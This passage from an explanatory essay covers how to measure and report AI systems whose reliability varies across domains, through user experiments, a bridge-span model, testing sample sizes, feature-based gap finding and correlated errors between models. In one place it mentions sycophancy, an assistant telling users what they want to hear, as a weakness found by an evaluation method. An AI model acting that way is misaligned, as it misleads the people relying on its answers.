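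Similarity can still be useful despite this. *Reliabilism and Defeat* draws a parallel with David Lewis's theory of "if" sentences, which evaluates them by looking at the most similar possible world in which the "if" part is true. Kit Fine objected that Nixon would plausibly have caused a nuclear war if he had pressed the button, even though a world after such a war would be very unlike ours. Most philosophers took this as a reason to work out which respects of similarity matter rather than to reject Lewis's theory.

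Buijsman says that the range must not depend on where the system happens to succeed, and that it should be reasonably large but not too large. He is right that the nurse needs to know the model's accuracy on cases like this one. But somebody still has to decide which cases count as similar, and medical knowledge about infants will help with that more than a general theory of justification.

### Strange intelligence

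The same difficulty affects claims about how intelligent an AI system is overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings on one scale and has AI progress along it from narrow systems through human-level general intelligence to superintelligence. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems that combine superhuman skills with serious deficits "savant systems".

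Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Measuring intelligence on a single scale would require dividing all possible tasks into kinds, weighting the kinds and combining the scores. One such scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

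Using people as the standard doesn't solve this, because human abilities are also selective. People learn languages easily but have little working memory, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a dolphin could just as unfairly judge people by how well they cope in its environment.

They propose asking instead how familiar an intelligence is, meaning how much it resembles ours. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it works the way human intelligence does. A dog's intelligence, for example, is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is the least familiar intelligence so far, because it differs from every animal in its physical basis, its origins and the source of its goals. One should therefore expect it to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, even within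 a single domain. In his blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel credits the idea to Chilson's unpublished work.

Their main conclusion is a warning to sceptics that a bizarre mistake on one kind of task, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't refute a system's general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't refute ours, and to enthusiasts that an excellent score on a single kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't establish a broad range of humanlike abilities. They add that unfamiliar minds may deserve moral concern, but that such minds might be intelligent without being sentient, whereas in animals the two may go together.

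The warning to sceptics is sound, but it doesn't require giving up the single scale. Even if one general ability determined the probability of success on each task, a very able system would still occasionally make an absurd mistake. The warning to enthusiasts is right about a single test but weaker for a varied set of tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that five scores are often enough to predict a model's other scores fairly closely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information only "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and on existing AI benchmarks the correlations are mostly strong.

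They also expect people to keep outperforming AI at some tasks for as long as the two have different architectures. That doesn't follow, because although a different architecture is a reason to expect different mistakes, an AI system could still come to outperform people even in its worst domain.

### Is a taxonomy useless if it isn't unique?

Even if no way of dividing up tasks is uniquely correct, some conclusions hold under almost any plausible division. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who don't dismiss every division as arbitrary, accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

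Other conclusions depend on the weights, and one can calculate how. Suppose model A scores 20% in one domain and 95% in all the others, while model B scores 80% everywhere. If the weak domain has weight $w$, A's average is $0.95 - 0.75w$, so A scores higher when $w$ is below 20%. No neutral weighting determines which model is better overall, but a user who knows roughly how often the weak domain comes up can still choose between them.

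Rival taxonomies can also be tested against each other. Roth and Tolbert distinguish the reference class problem for one individual, which they think statistics can't solve, from the problem for many predictions at once, which it can largely solve. Suppose that $f_1$ predicts the model's chance of success on each question from the subject, and $f_2$ predicts it from the patient's age. Let $S$ be the set of questions on which $f_1$ is higher than $f_2$ by more than $\epsilon$, and let $a_S$ be the model's actual accuracy on them. Then

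$$\left|\mathbb{E}[f_1 \mid S] - a_S\right| + \left|\mathbb{E}[f_2 \mid S] - a_S\right| > \epsilon,$$

so at least one of the predictions is wrong by more than $\epsilon/2$ on average across $S$. If one taxonomy predicts 88% for infant doses and the other 60%, at least one of them must be off by 14 points or more, and about 50 new infant questions would usually show which.

The evaluator can then correct the worse prediction and look for the next large disagreement. Roth and Tolbert argue that after this process, two sets of predictions can't still differ substantially on a large share of cases. A related method, multicalibration, requires predictions to match the observed rate in many overlapping classes, such as infants, this drug and injections. Neither method can determine the chance that this answer to the nurse is right, and both need enough data from the cases where predictions disagree.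 But they are good evidence that a taxonomy can be useful without being the only correct one.

### Four rules for drawing boundaries

Evaluators can draw boundaries by subject, by shared cause of error, by predictive power or by the decision at stake. (They can also group tasks by demand level, a rating of how much of a given ability each task requires.)

| Rule | Possible class for the nurse's question | Advantage | Weakness |
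|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Infant dosing | People recognise it, and evaluators can fix it before testing | Its questions may fail for unrelated reasons |
| Shared cause of error | All questions with a dose per kilogram, including those about animals | Suggests where else the error will occur and how to repair it | The cause is often unknown |
| Predictive power | Whatever class best predicts success on new questions | Estimates the chance of a right answer most directly | Easy to fit to noise |
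| Decision at stake | The questions this ward asks, in the proportions in which it asks them | Matches the user's own risk | May not apply to other users |

The usual rule is to draw domains by subject, which works well if subjects differ in difficulty. It is also the easiest rule to abuse. A company embarrassed by the infant results can report the 94% for medicine, in which the six infant errors are only 0.6% of the items. It can also redefine dosing as "dosing for patients over one year old", which raises the score from 88% to 92% without changing the model.

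**Shared cause of error.** If the model confuses a dose per day with a single dose, it will probably make the same mistake about cats and miss some questions about adults. A class based on that confusion would cut across subjects and could lead directly to a repair. But a cause can be described more or less generally, as the boiling water example shows. A defender of the model can describe it so narrowly that each failure becomes an isolated quirk, then say that the model can calculate doses "apart from" those quirks. The defender can also describe it as broadly as "a slip in arithmetic" and point out that the model rarely makes such slips. A critic can also describe the cause too broadly, as "lack of understanding", which would fit any error.

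**Predictive power.** Wesley Salmon's version of this rule, as Buchholz describes it, starts with a broad class and divides it by every property known to change the probability of the outcome, and by no others. With $B$ as a right answer, $A$ as the broad class and $C$ as the further property, $C$ is relevant if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \ne P(B \mid A).$$

In the invented data, dosing questions about infants appear to be harder than other dosing questions. If they were no harder, the chance of six or more of the 14 dosing errors falling among them would be about 0.2%.

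That figure assumes the evaluator had infants in mind beforehand. Someone who tries 100 unrelated ways of dividing the questions has about a 21% chance of finding, by luck, at least one class that looks this bad. The same search can find a class that looks good, which a company could then advertise. Testing the chosen class on new questions is the best protection. Buchholz argues that some deep neural networks can take account of very many properties without fitting noise, which would solve the problem in certain cases. Roth and Tolbert disagree, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same individual.

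**The decision at stake.** Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends starting with an operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of request in actual use. For a system that always responds to request $x$ in the same way, let $O(x)$ be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The probability of failure on the next request is then

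$$\sum_x O(x)\, P_{\text{use}}(x).$$

Two users of the same system can therefore face very different risks. If 2% of a general hospital's dosing questions are about infants, the invented model will answer about 92% of the hospital's questions correctly, compared with 60% on a ward that treats only infants.

Zhao uses a study of nine large IBM software products to show why frequency matters. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A long list of strange errors may therefore matter less to a user than one error in a common task.

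Frequency doesn't measure severity, however. Durán discusses Paul Humphreys's argument that one sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if its success rate barely changes. Durán finds the challenge compelling but thinks reliabilism can meet it. For the nurse, a tenfold overdose and a slightly imprecise dose are both wrong answers, but they need separate limits. Conee and Feldman accept that the standard for calling something "reliable" rises with the stakes, but point out that this doesn't determine which class has to meet it. An operational profile defines the class, which then has to meet a standard set by the possible harm.

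Whoever defines the intended use can abuse this rule. A company can declare every failure to be outside the intended use, or average over all its customers so that the ward's infants barely affect the result. Harding and Sharadin's deployment-specific abilities carry the same risk, because a model can have such an ability by succeeding only on the tasks that the deployment includes.

### When a boundary protects a claim

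Much of this abuse relies on an ambiguity. "The model is reliable in medicine" can mean that it is usually right on medical questions on average, or that it is usually right in every part of medicine. On the first reading, widening the class helps to hide a failure, because results on the other questions keep the average high. On the second, it makes the claim harder to defend, because the claim must also hold for each part added. The invented model meets a 90% standard for medicine on average, but not in every part of it.

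Narrowing a class is sometimes justified. If a hospital finds that a model is unreliable for infants and permits its use only for adults, the narrower claim is more accurate and the restriction protects patients. The narrower claim becomes misleading when people still understand it as the broader one, for example because the model is advertised for "drug dosing" with the age limit in small print.

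For the nurse's decision, infant dosing is the best of the four rows to start from, even though it has only 15 items. The broader classes give tighter intervals, but their averages mostly reflect other patients. The infant interval runs from 36% to 80%, so the nurse should look the dose up elsewhere, and the hospital should test more infant questions before it allows the model to be used for infants. The chosen boundary should apply to good results as well as bad ones. If a company excluded infant questions from "dosing" when the model failed on them, it should not count them again once a new version answers them correctly, unless it also restores the old failures to the record.

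## Can users and evaluators tell where a system is unreliable?

Users can learn where an AI system is unreliable if its tasks are clearly labelled by type and they soon find out whether each answer was right. Everyday use often meets neither condition, and people then apply their impression of the system on one type of task to other types. Evaluators need about 20 questions to check whether a model is usually wrong in a listed domain. They need hundreds to show that a domain is nearly free of errors, and a larger sample doesn't help with a domain that nobody has thought to test.

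### The consultants' experiment

The best-known evidence about users comes from a 2023 experiment in which 758 Boston Consulting Group staff did realistic consulting work with or without GPT-4, then the most capable model available (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). After the consultants completed a practice task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

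About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, a job split into 18 tasks such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had confirmed that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than consultants without it and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders gave their work about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI.

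The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the accompanying notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The designers wanted a problem that people would solve well but GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of guidance.

| Group | Right brand | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) |
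|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders who scored coherence didn't know which brand was right. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 wrote more coherent recommendations than those without it, so a manager who judged the work by how well it read would have been misled. Advice on using GPT-4 didn't help people notice the problem. The group that received it did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

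The participants were working in their own field, and most could solve the problem unaided. But the experiment included only one task of this kind, which its designers built so that GPT-4 would fail. It therefore shows that relying on a model for a task it does badly can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens at work. GPT-4 is also much less capable than current models, so the brand problem may no longer be hard for them.

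### How people generalise from a few answers

Nobody can try a model on everything, so users generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this. In each, a person estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could predict the changes much better than chance.

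Sensible generalisations can still be wrong, as an example from the same paper shows. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests the first model will probably give it only arithmetic and get right answers every time. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics. If that user's questions divide equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model can do more than the first.

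Vafa and colleagues also report that, of eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on an answer, and worst when they needed 99%. The second result is weak because the eight scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the calculation used a language model's predictions of people's beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves.

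People's expectations of an AI system depend partly on what they would find hard themselves. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was uncorrelated with how hard people found each problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for people. Their estimate of its chance of success fell by about three percentage points for every ten-point rise in the human failure rate. They also rated it lower after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

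In a second experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system. Human solvers succeeded on 78% of blue problems and 23% of green ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each colour. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for green problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers in a humanlike way, 55% of participants ended up using this policy and 34% gave the AI both colours. When the instructions described the AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it both colours.

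Most people found the boundary, but they had 30 problems of each kind, colour coding that showed which kind each problem was, and immediate feedback on whoever they picked. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a will has no colour coding, and may learn only years later that the answer was wrong.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people judge an AI assistant when they use it for different tasks. They set its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Each of 240 people completed ten rounds of each task, with the task order varied, and saw the correct answer after every round. People who believed the assistant was ten points more accurate at the end of one task tended to start the next believing it was about three points more accurate.

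The researchers treat this as irrational because someone facing an unrelated task should start afresh, but that standard seems too strict. Real models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a good record in one domain is some evidence about the next. Carrying over three points in ten may be too little for an average pair of benchmarks. Carrying them over becomes a serious mistake in the exceptional domain, where the model's general record is misleading.

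Participants were also slow to learn within a task, changing their beliefs by only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose a user expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of ten observations. If the assistant then gets three of its next ten answers right, the user's estimate should fall to $(8+3)/20 = 55\%$ by Bayes' rule. With half that change, it falls only to about 68%, so the user still thinks the assistant is usually right after it got seven of ten answers wrong.

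A third experiment complicates the idea that people react most to "stupid" mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

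The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance, though they also lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors as long as it is easy to see. For example, calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on them without hesitation. However, someone using a system with a weak domain needs to learn which tasks to avoid, and the average bid doesn't show whether participants learned this about the diagrams.

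### What is it worth to know where the errors are?

The economist Joshua Gans treats this as a problem of missing information. In Gans (2026), *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an AI system is like a bridge that rests on pylons. The pylons are tasks whose answers it knows, and between them it has to interpolate, so the longest spans are the most dangerous. Imagine a bridge made of alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The mean span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the mean span underfoot is

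$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres should refuse the bridge, but would accept it if they relied on the engineer's figure.

The full model has the same structure:

1. Tasks lie along a line, and nearby tasks have similar answers. The difference between the right answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them.
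2. The system knows the right answers at points scattered at random, with an average of $\lambda$ points per unit of distance. Gaps between known points therefore have an average length of $1/\lambda$.
3. For a task inside a gap of length $X$, at distance $d$ from one end, the system draws a straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2 = d(X-d)/X$, which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. Averaged over the gap, it is $X/6$.
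4. A task chosen at random is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one. The average gap around such a task is $2/\lambda$, twice the ordinary average, so the expected error is $\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{2}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$.
5. Using the system is worth $1 - \sigma^2/q$ to the user, and not using it is worth 0. The number $q$ is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check.

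A user who can't see the error on each task, whom Gans calls "blind", has to accept or reject the system as a whole. Such a user should adopt it only if

$$q \ge \frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

The ratio of the two sides, $R = 3\lambda q$, summarises the user's position. At $R = 1$ the blind user just breaks even. Someone who could see the error on each task would do better by using the system only where $\sigma^2$ is below $q$. Working out the formulas for three values of $R$ gives these results, where a perfect answer is worth 1:

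| $R$ | Tasks on which using the system does more harm than good | Average value to a blind user | Average value to a user who can see each task's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 0 (declines to use it) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Knowing where a system's errors lie helps most when a user without that knowledge would be undecided about using the system. A system that isn't worth using for every question can still be very useful to somebody who knows which of its answers to ignore. Once the system is good enough to use without knowing where it fails, that knowledge helps much less.

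Denser coverage shortens every gap in proportion. With twice as many pylons, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling up AI systems improves reliability without making it more even, which would explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise. This holds for the relative lengths of the gaps. For a user with a fixed tolerance, though, most gaps become too small to matter, and the share of harmful tasks in the table falls from 39% to 12% as coverage doubles.

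The inspection paradox depends on how users' tasks are distributed. The model spreads tasks evenly along the line, but real users' tasks may cluster where coverage is good, both because people mostly ask common questions and because developers collect data on what people ask. If a walker spent 80% of the distance on the short spans, the mean length of the span the walker was on would be $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 8 = 3.2$ metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 would be too pessimistic.

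Benchmarks don't necessarily use the engineer's figure, which counts each gap once, because they score individual tasks. If a benchmark's builders sample tasks as users meet them, it already gives long gaps their full weight. If they drop the questions that current models can solve, it gives long gaps too much weight. Gans accepts that the result depends on how a benchmark samples tasks. His model is theoretical and he doesn't estimate $\lambda$ or $q$ for any real system, so the difference between 5 and 6.8 is a reason to check the sampling, not an estimate of how far benchmarks mislead.

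Knowing where a system makes errors is useful however this dispute is resolved, as long as its error rate varies across tasks and users have an alternative for the tasks it does badly.

### How many questions does a domain need?

An evaluator could tell users where a system is unreliable, but showing that it is very reliable in a domain takes a lot of testing. A model with a 1% error rate answers $n$ questions without a mistake with probability $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So an evaluator needs about 300 questions without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Testing 50 domains this way takes about 15,000 questions, each with a checked reference answer.

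Even 299 questions may not be enough, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, which comfortably meets the standard, would answer them all correctly only 22% of the time. Allowing one error raises the requirement to about 470 questions per domain.

Finding out whether a model is usually wrong in a domain takes far fewer questions. Suppose the evaluator asks 20 questions and requires at least 15 right answers. A model with 50% accuracy would pass 2% of the time, while a model with 95% accuracy would almost always pass. Testing fifty domains this way would take 1,000 questions, which a company or a hospital could easily manage. Evaluators therefore have little excuse for missing a domain on the list in which a model gets most questions wrong.

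The test questions have to be a fair sample of those that come up in use. Asking the same 20 questions five times is not the same as asking 100 different ones, because the repeats show only whether the model is consistent on those 20.

Testing many domains also produces false alarms. If a model is equally good in all 50 domains and the evaluator tests each for a deficit at the 5% level, an average of $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ will look weak by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 92%. The three lowest-scoring domains may therefore be no weaker than the rest.

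Evaluators can rule out most false alarms by retesting each flagged domain on new questions. At the same 5% level, the average number of false alarms would fall from 2.5 to about 0.1. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of how weak a domain is, because the evaluator flagged it partly because of bad luck on the first test. A stricter threshold on the first test would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more domains that really are weak.

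### Finding weak groups that nobody listed

All of this assumes that someone has already defined the domains. Researchers have also tried to automatically find groups of questions that a model answers badly. EvalTree sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly specific skills and marks the branches where a model does badly. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* instead groups questions by the model's internal activity as it processes them.

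It relies on a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network, trained to rewrite a language model's internal state as a combination of a few active features out of a list of tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept. An automatic procedure then gives it a label, such as "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". The analysis has four steps:

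1. Run every benchmark question through the model and record how strongly each feature responds, averaged over the question's tokens. Call this $s_{c,i}$ for feature $c$ and question $i$.
2. Record the model's score on each question, $m_i$, from 0 to 1.
3. For each feature, calculate an average score that gives more weight to the questions on which it responds more strongly:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}.$$

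4. Average this over all the benchmarks in which the feature responds, giving each benchmark equal weight, and look at the features with the lowest results.

Suppose a feature for wills responds with strength 0.8 to a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 to one it gets right. Its score is $0.2/(0.8+0.2) = 20\%$. The extra computation is small compared with running the benchmarks, and nobody has to choose the groups beforehand.

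The researchers applied this method to five small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and more than a dozen benchmarks. It found some known weaknesses, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also found gaps in the benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, 314 features, including some related to law and to how the assistant discusses its own instructions, hardly responded to any question in a set of ten benchmarks. Features related to football and to the start of a new conversation were among the best covered.

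Poor coverage of a feature isn't always a fault in a benchmark, because the feature may be irrelevant to what the benchmark tests, as football is to a maths test. When another language model judged which of Llama's features were relevant to each benchmark, the share judged relevant ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%, depending on the benchmark.

False alarms are a bigger problem here than with 50 listed domains, because Llama's autoencoder has more than 45,000 features. Suppose that 1,000 of them each respond to only three questions, and that the model gets 60% of questions right overall. By chance, about $1{,}000 \times 0.4^3 = 64$ would have a score of zero. The paper formally defines a weakness as a score very close to zero, so it would count these chance results and miss a concept covered by many questions on which the model is right 20% of the time. Ranking the features by score avoids that cutoff,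 but each suspected weakness still needs to be tested on new questions.

The method also can't find a weakness that no feature represents. If a model's early stages lose the detail that separates two kinds of question, its features can't separate them either, even though this loss may be why the model fails. The benchmarks must also include questions from the weak group. An evaluator without access to a model's internal state can sort the questions with another model's autoencoder. This makes the method usable on commercial models, but the groups then reflect the other model's distinctions.

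A targeted search, like the one that exposed KataGo's weakness, can work without existing questions, but it needs a way to grade answers to new ones. In Go, the rules determine the winner of every game, while in law or medicine someone has to judge each new answer.

### Why one model is a poor check on another

The cheapest way to check a model's answers is to have another model judge them, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies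 and had different designs.

Shared mistakes make agreement least informative where it matters most. Imagine two models that are each right 95% of the time in most domains and 20% of the time in one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that whether one is right on a question is independent of whether the other is, within each domain, and that they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. In an ordinary domain, an answer on which they agree is right with probability

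$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.05^2 \times 0.6} \approx 99.8\%.$$

In the weak domain, it is right with probability

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.8^2 \times 0.6} \approx 9\%.$$

When two models agree, a user who doesn't know which domain a question belongs to can't tell whether both are right or both are making the same mistake. Adding a third or fourth model with the same weakness would make the agreement more convincing but the answer no more likely to be right. Go programs are an extreme case, since at least six overrate encircled groups.

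Evaluators can find some errors by looking for questions on which models disagree. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so the evaluator can send that question to an expert. This search misses questions on which the models give the same wrong answer. Finding those errors takes a different kind of check, such as running the code, looking up the statute or asking a pharmacist.

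### Does confidence fall where accuracy does?

A model could also show users where it is unreliable by reporting lower confidence in its weak domains. In Gans's terms, a confidence rating is a noisy signal of $\sigma^2$. The more closely the rating follows the real error, the nearer a user gets to the last column of the table above. If the model reports 90% confidence everywhere, its ratings don't help the user tell which domains are weak.

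In early tests, models remained confident on questions that were much too hard for them. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, they asked each model how confident it was in each answer. None of the models they first tested got more than 15% of the questions right, yet the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for every model.

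That result probably overstates the problem. The exam's builders kept questions that leading models had failed, which favours questions where a wrong answer looks right. Experts later corrected many of the questions or reference answers, and a model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Newer systems also do better on other tests. In Rabanser and colleagues' trials, for example, the most accurate agent was much better than the least accurate one at predicting its own success.

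Models can also decline to answer. The two configurations of Gemini 4 that rarely guess on the AA-Omniscience test give users a much clearer warning than Claude Fable 5.2 does, at least about facts the models can't recall.

However, these results each cover a whole test, and good calibration overall is compatible with severe overconfidence in one domain. The comparison has to be within the domain:

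$$\text{overconfidence in } d = \text{average confidence in } d - \text{accuracy in } d.$$

Showing that a model is overconfident in a domain takes fewer questions than proving it is reliable there. If a model reports 90% confidence on 50 questions about inheritance and gets 30 of them right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

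A model's confidence is probably a poor guide in the domains where it makes systematic errors. The model may have some sign that it is guessing about a subject it has never seen, but it may have none when it applies a familiar rule where the rule doesn't hold, because the rule has worked nearly everywhere else. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but high confidence in an untested domain is weak evidence that the answer is right.

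### Strange errors and responsibility

If neither users nor evaluators could have known about a weakness, it is unclear who should answer for the harm it causes. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, the philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) discuss the hardest cases, which they call strange errors. An error is strange if it results from a change to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if it would strike people as wildly wrong if they knew the truth. Deliberate attacks can cause such errors, but so can ordinary photographs that happen to confuse a classifier. Their medical example is a system that diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis because of some obscure pattern in the data.

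Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no count of errors can fully measure how well an AI system's record justifies believing its output. For example, an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases might disagree with an AI system that has been right in 990 about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. The AI has the better record, but people know roughly what a doctor's mistakes look like because they make similar ones themselves. They have no such knowledge of the AI's mistakes.

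The argument succeeds against simple error counts, but an evaluator can also weight errors by how serious they are. If each of the oncologist's 50 errors does one unit of harm, the doctor's total is 50. If nine of the AI's ten errors also do one unit each and the tenth does 100, the AI's total is 109. In practice, though, nobody can estimate the frequency of rare disasters from a small record. After 1,000 cases without a strange error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

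One proposed safeguard, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs develop from work by Paul Humphreys, would allow only systems whose errors never exceed an agreed limit. They argue that testing cannot prove a system will always stay within the limit. They also argue that the rule could exclude a very accurate system that occasionally makes strange errors in favour of a less accurate one whose errors look familiar, which might leave patients worse off.

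On responsibility, they start from the common view that people are to blame for harm only if they knew of the risk or neglected a step that would have revealed it. They say no such step exists yet for strange errors, because no general theory predicts which inputs will cause them. Many organisations may also have contributed to a single medical system, which makes it even harder to hold any one party responsible. They therefore recommend compensation schemes that don't depend on finding someone at fault.

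Developers and hospitals are still responsible for ordinary errors that careful testing would have revealed. They should also plan for strange errors in general, since they know that such errors happen. Patients may need to be told that strange errors are possible before they consent to treatment that relies on AI.

Most weaknesses in a particular domain don't count as strange errors, because users could have tested for them. A hospital that uses a model for infant doses knows that infants are a distinct group, and it could have checked with 20 questions whether the model usually gets their doses wrong. If it didn't check, not knowing is no excuse. The same applies to a weakness that somebody has already reported, however bizarre it seemed at first.

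Developers can sometimes find weaknesses that nobody has reported. Nobody predicted how KataGo would misjudge encircled groups, but an automated opponent exposed the problem, and this required no theory of why it occurred. A developer who can afford a similar search but doesn't run one has neglected a step that might have revealed the danger. As methods of finding errors improve, there should therefore be fewer errors for which nobody is to blame.

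## How should uneven capabilities be measured and reported?

A report on a system with uneven capabilities should give its accuracy in each domain and put the weakest results beside the average. Evaluators can also rate how much of each ability a task requires, which helps them predict how a system will do on untested tasks. But these ratings can miss errors unrelated to difficulty, so they work best alongside results by domain.

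### Two models, four formats

Suppose a travel agency tests two models on 500 questions, 100 each about visas, baggage, refunds, insurance and routes. The first four domains mainly require knowledge of rules, while route questions require working out connections across time zones.

| Format | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84% | 80% | A |
| By domain: visas, baggage, refunds, insurance | 95% in each | 80% in each | A |
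| By domain: routes | 40% | 79% | B |
| Worst domain | 40% | 79% | B |
| Ability profile: knowledge of rules | 5.9 | 4.4 | A |
| Ability profile: reasoning | 3.6 | 5.3 | B |

The average is enough if customers ask about the five domains equally often, all mistakes are equally serious, and the agency will use one model for everything. Otherwise the results by domain are more useful, because the agency can weight them by its own mix of questions, or use model A for rules and model B for routes.

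A worst-domain score gives a quick warning, but it doesn't show which domain is weak or how often customers ask about it. It also depends on the number of domains. A model that is right 90% of the time in each of 50 domains, tested on 20 questions per domain, has an 89% chance of scoring 75% or less in at least one by bad luck. A developer can also raise the score by merging domains. If routes and insurance became one domain, model A's worst score would rise from 40% to about 68%.

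An ability profile describes how demanding a task a model can cope with. Each number is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. To keep the example simple, assume that only one ability matters for each question, and that success depends, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, on the gap between the model's ability $a$ and the question's demand $d$:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

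If the questions about rules have a knowledge demand of 3 and those about routes have a reasoning demand of 4, this formula reproduces the scores in the table. The agency can then estimate results for a job it hasn't tested. If rebooking passengers after a cancelled flight has a reasoning demand of 3, model A should succeed 65% of the time and model B 91%.

The estimate would be wrong if model A's failures had a narrower cause. For example, it might plan routes perfectly except for getting the day wrong whenever a route crosses the International Date Line, as 60 of the 100 test routes do. It would still score 40%, and its profile would still show low reasoning ability, even though it might rebook passengers within Europe without a mistake. Someone would have to read its incorrect answers to discover this.

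### How ADeLe builds a profile

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method for producing ability profiles from existing benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built the profiles in five steps:

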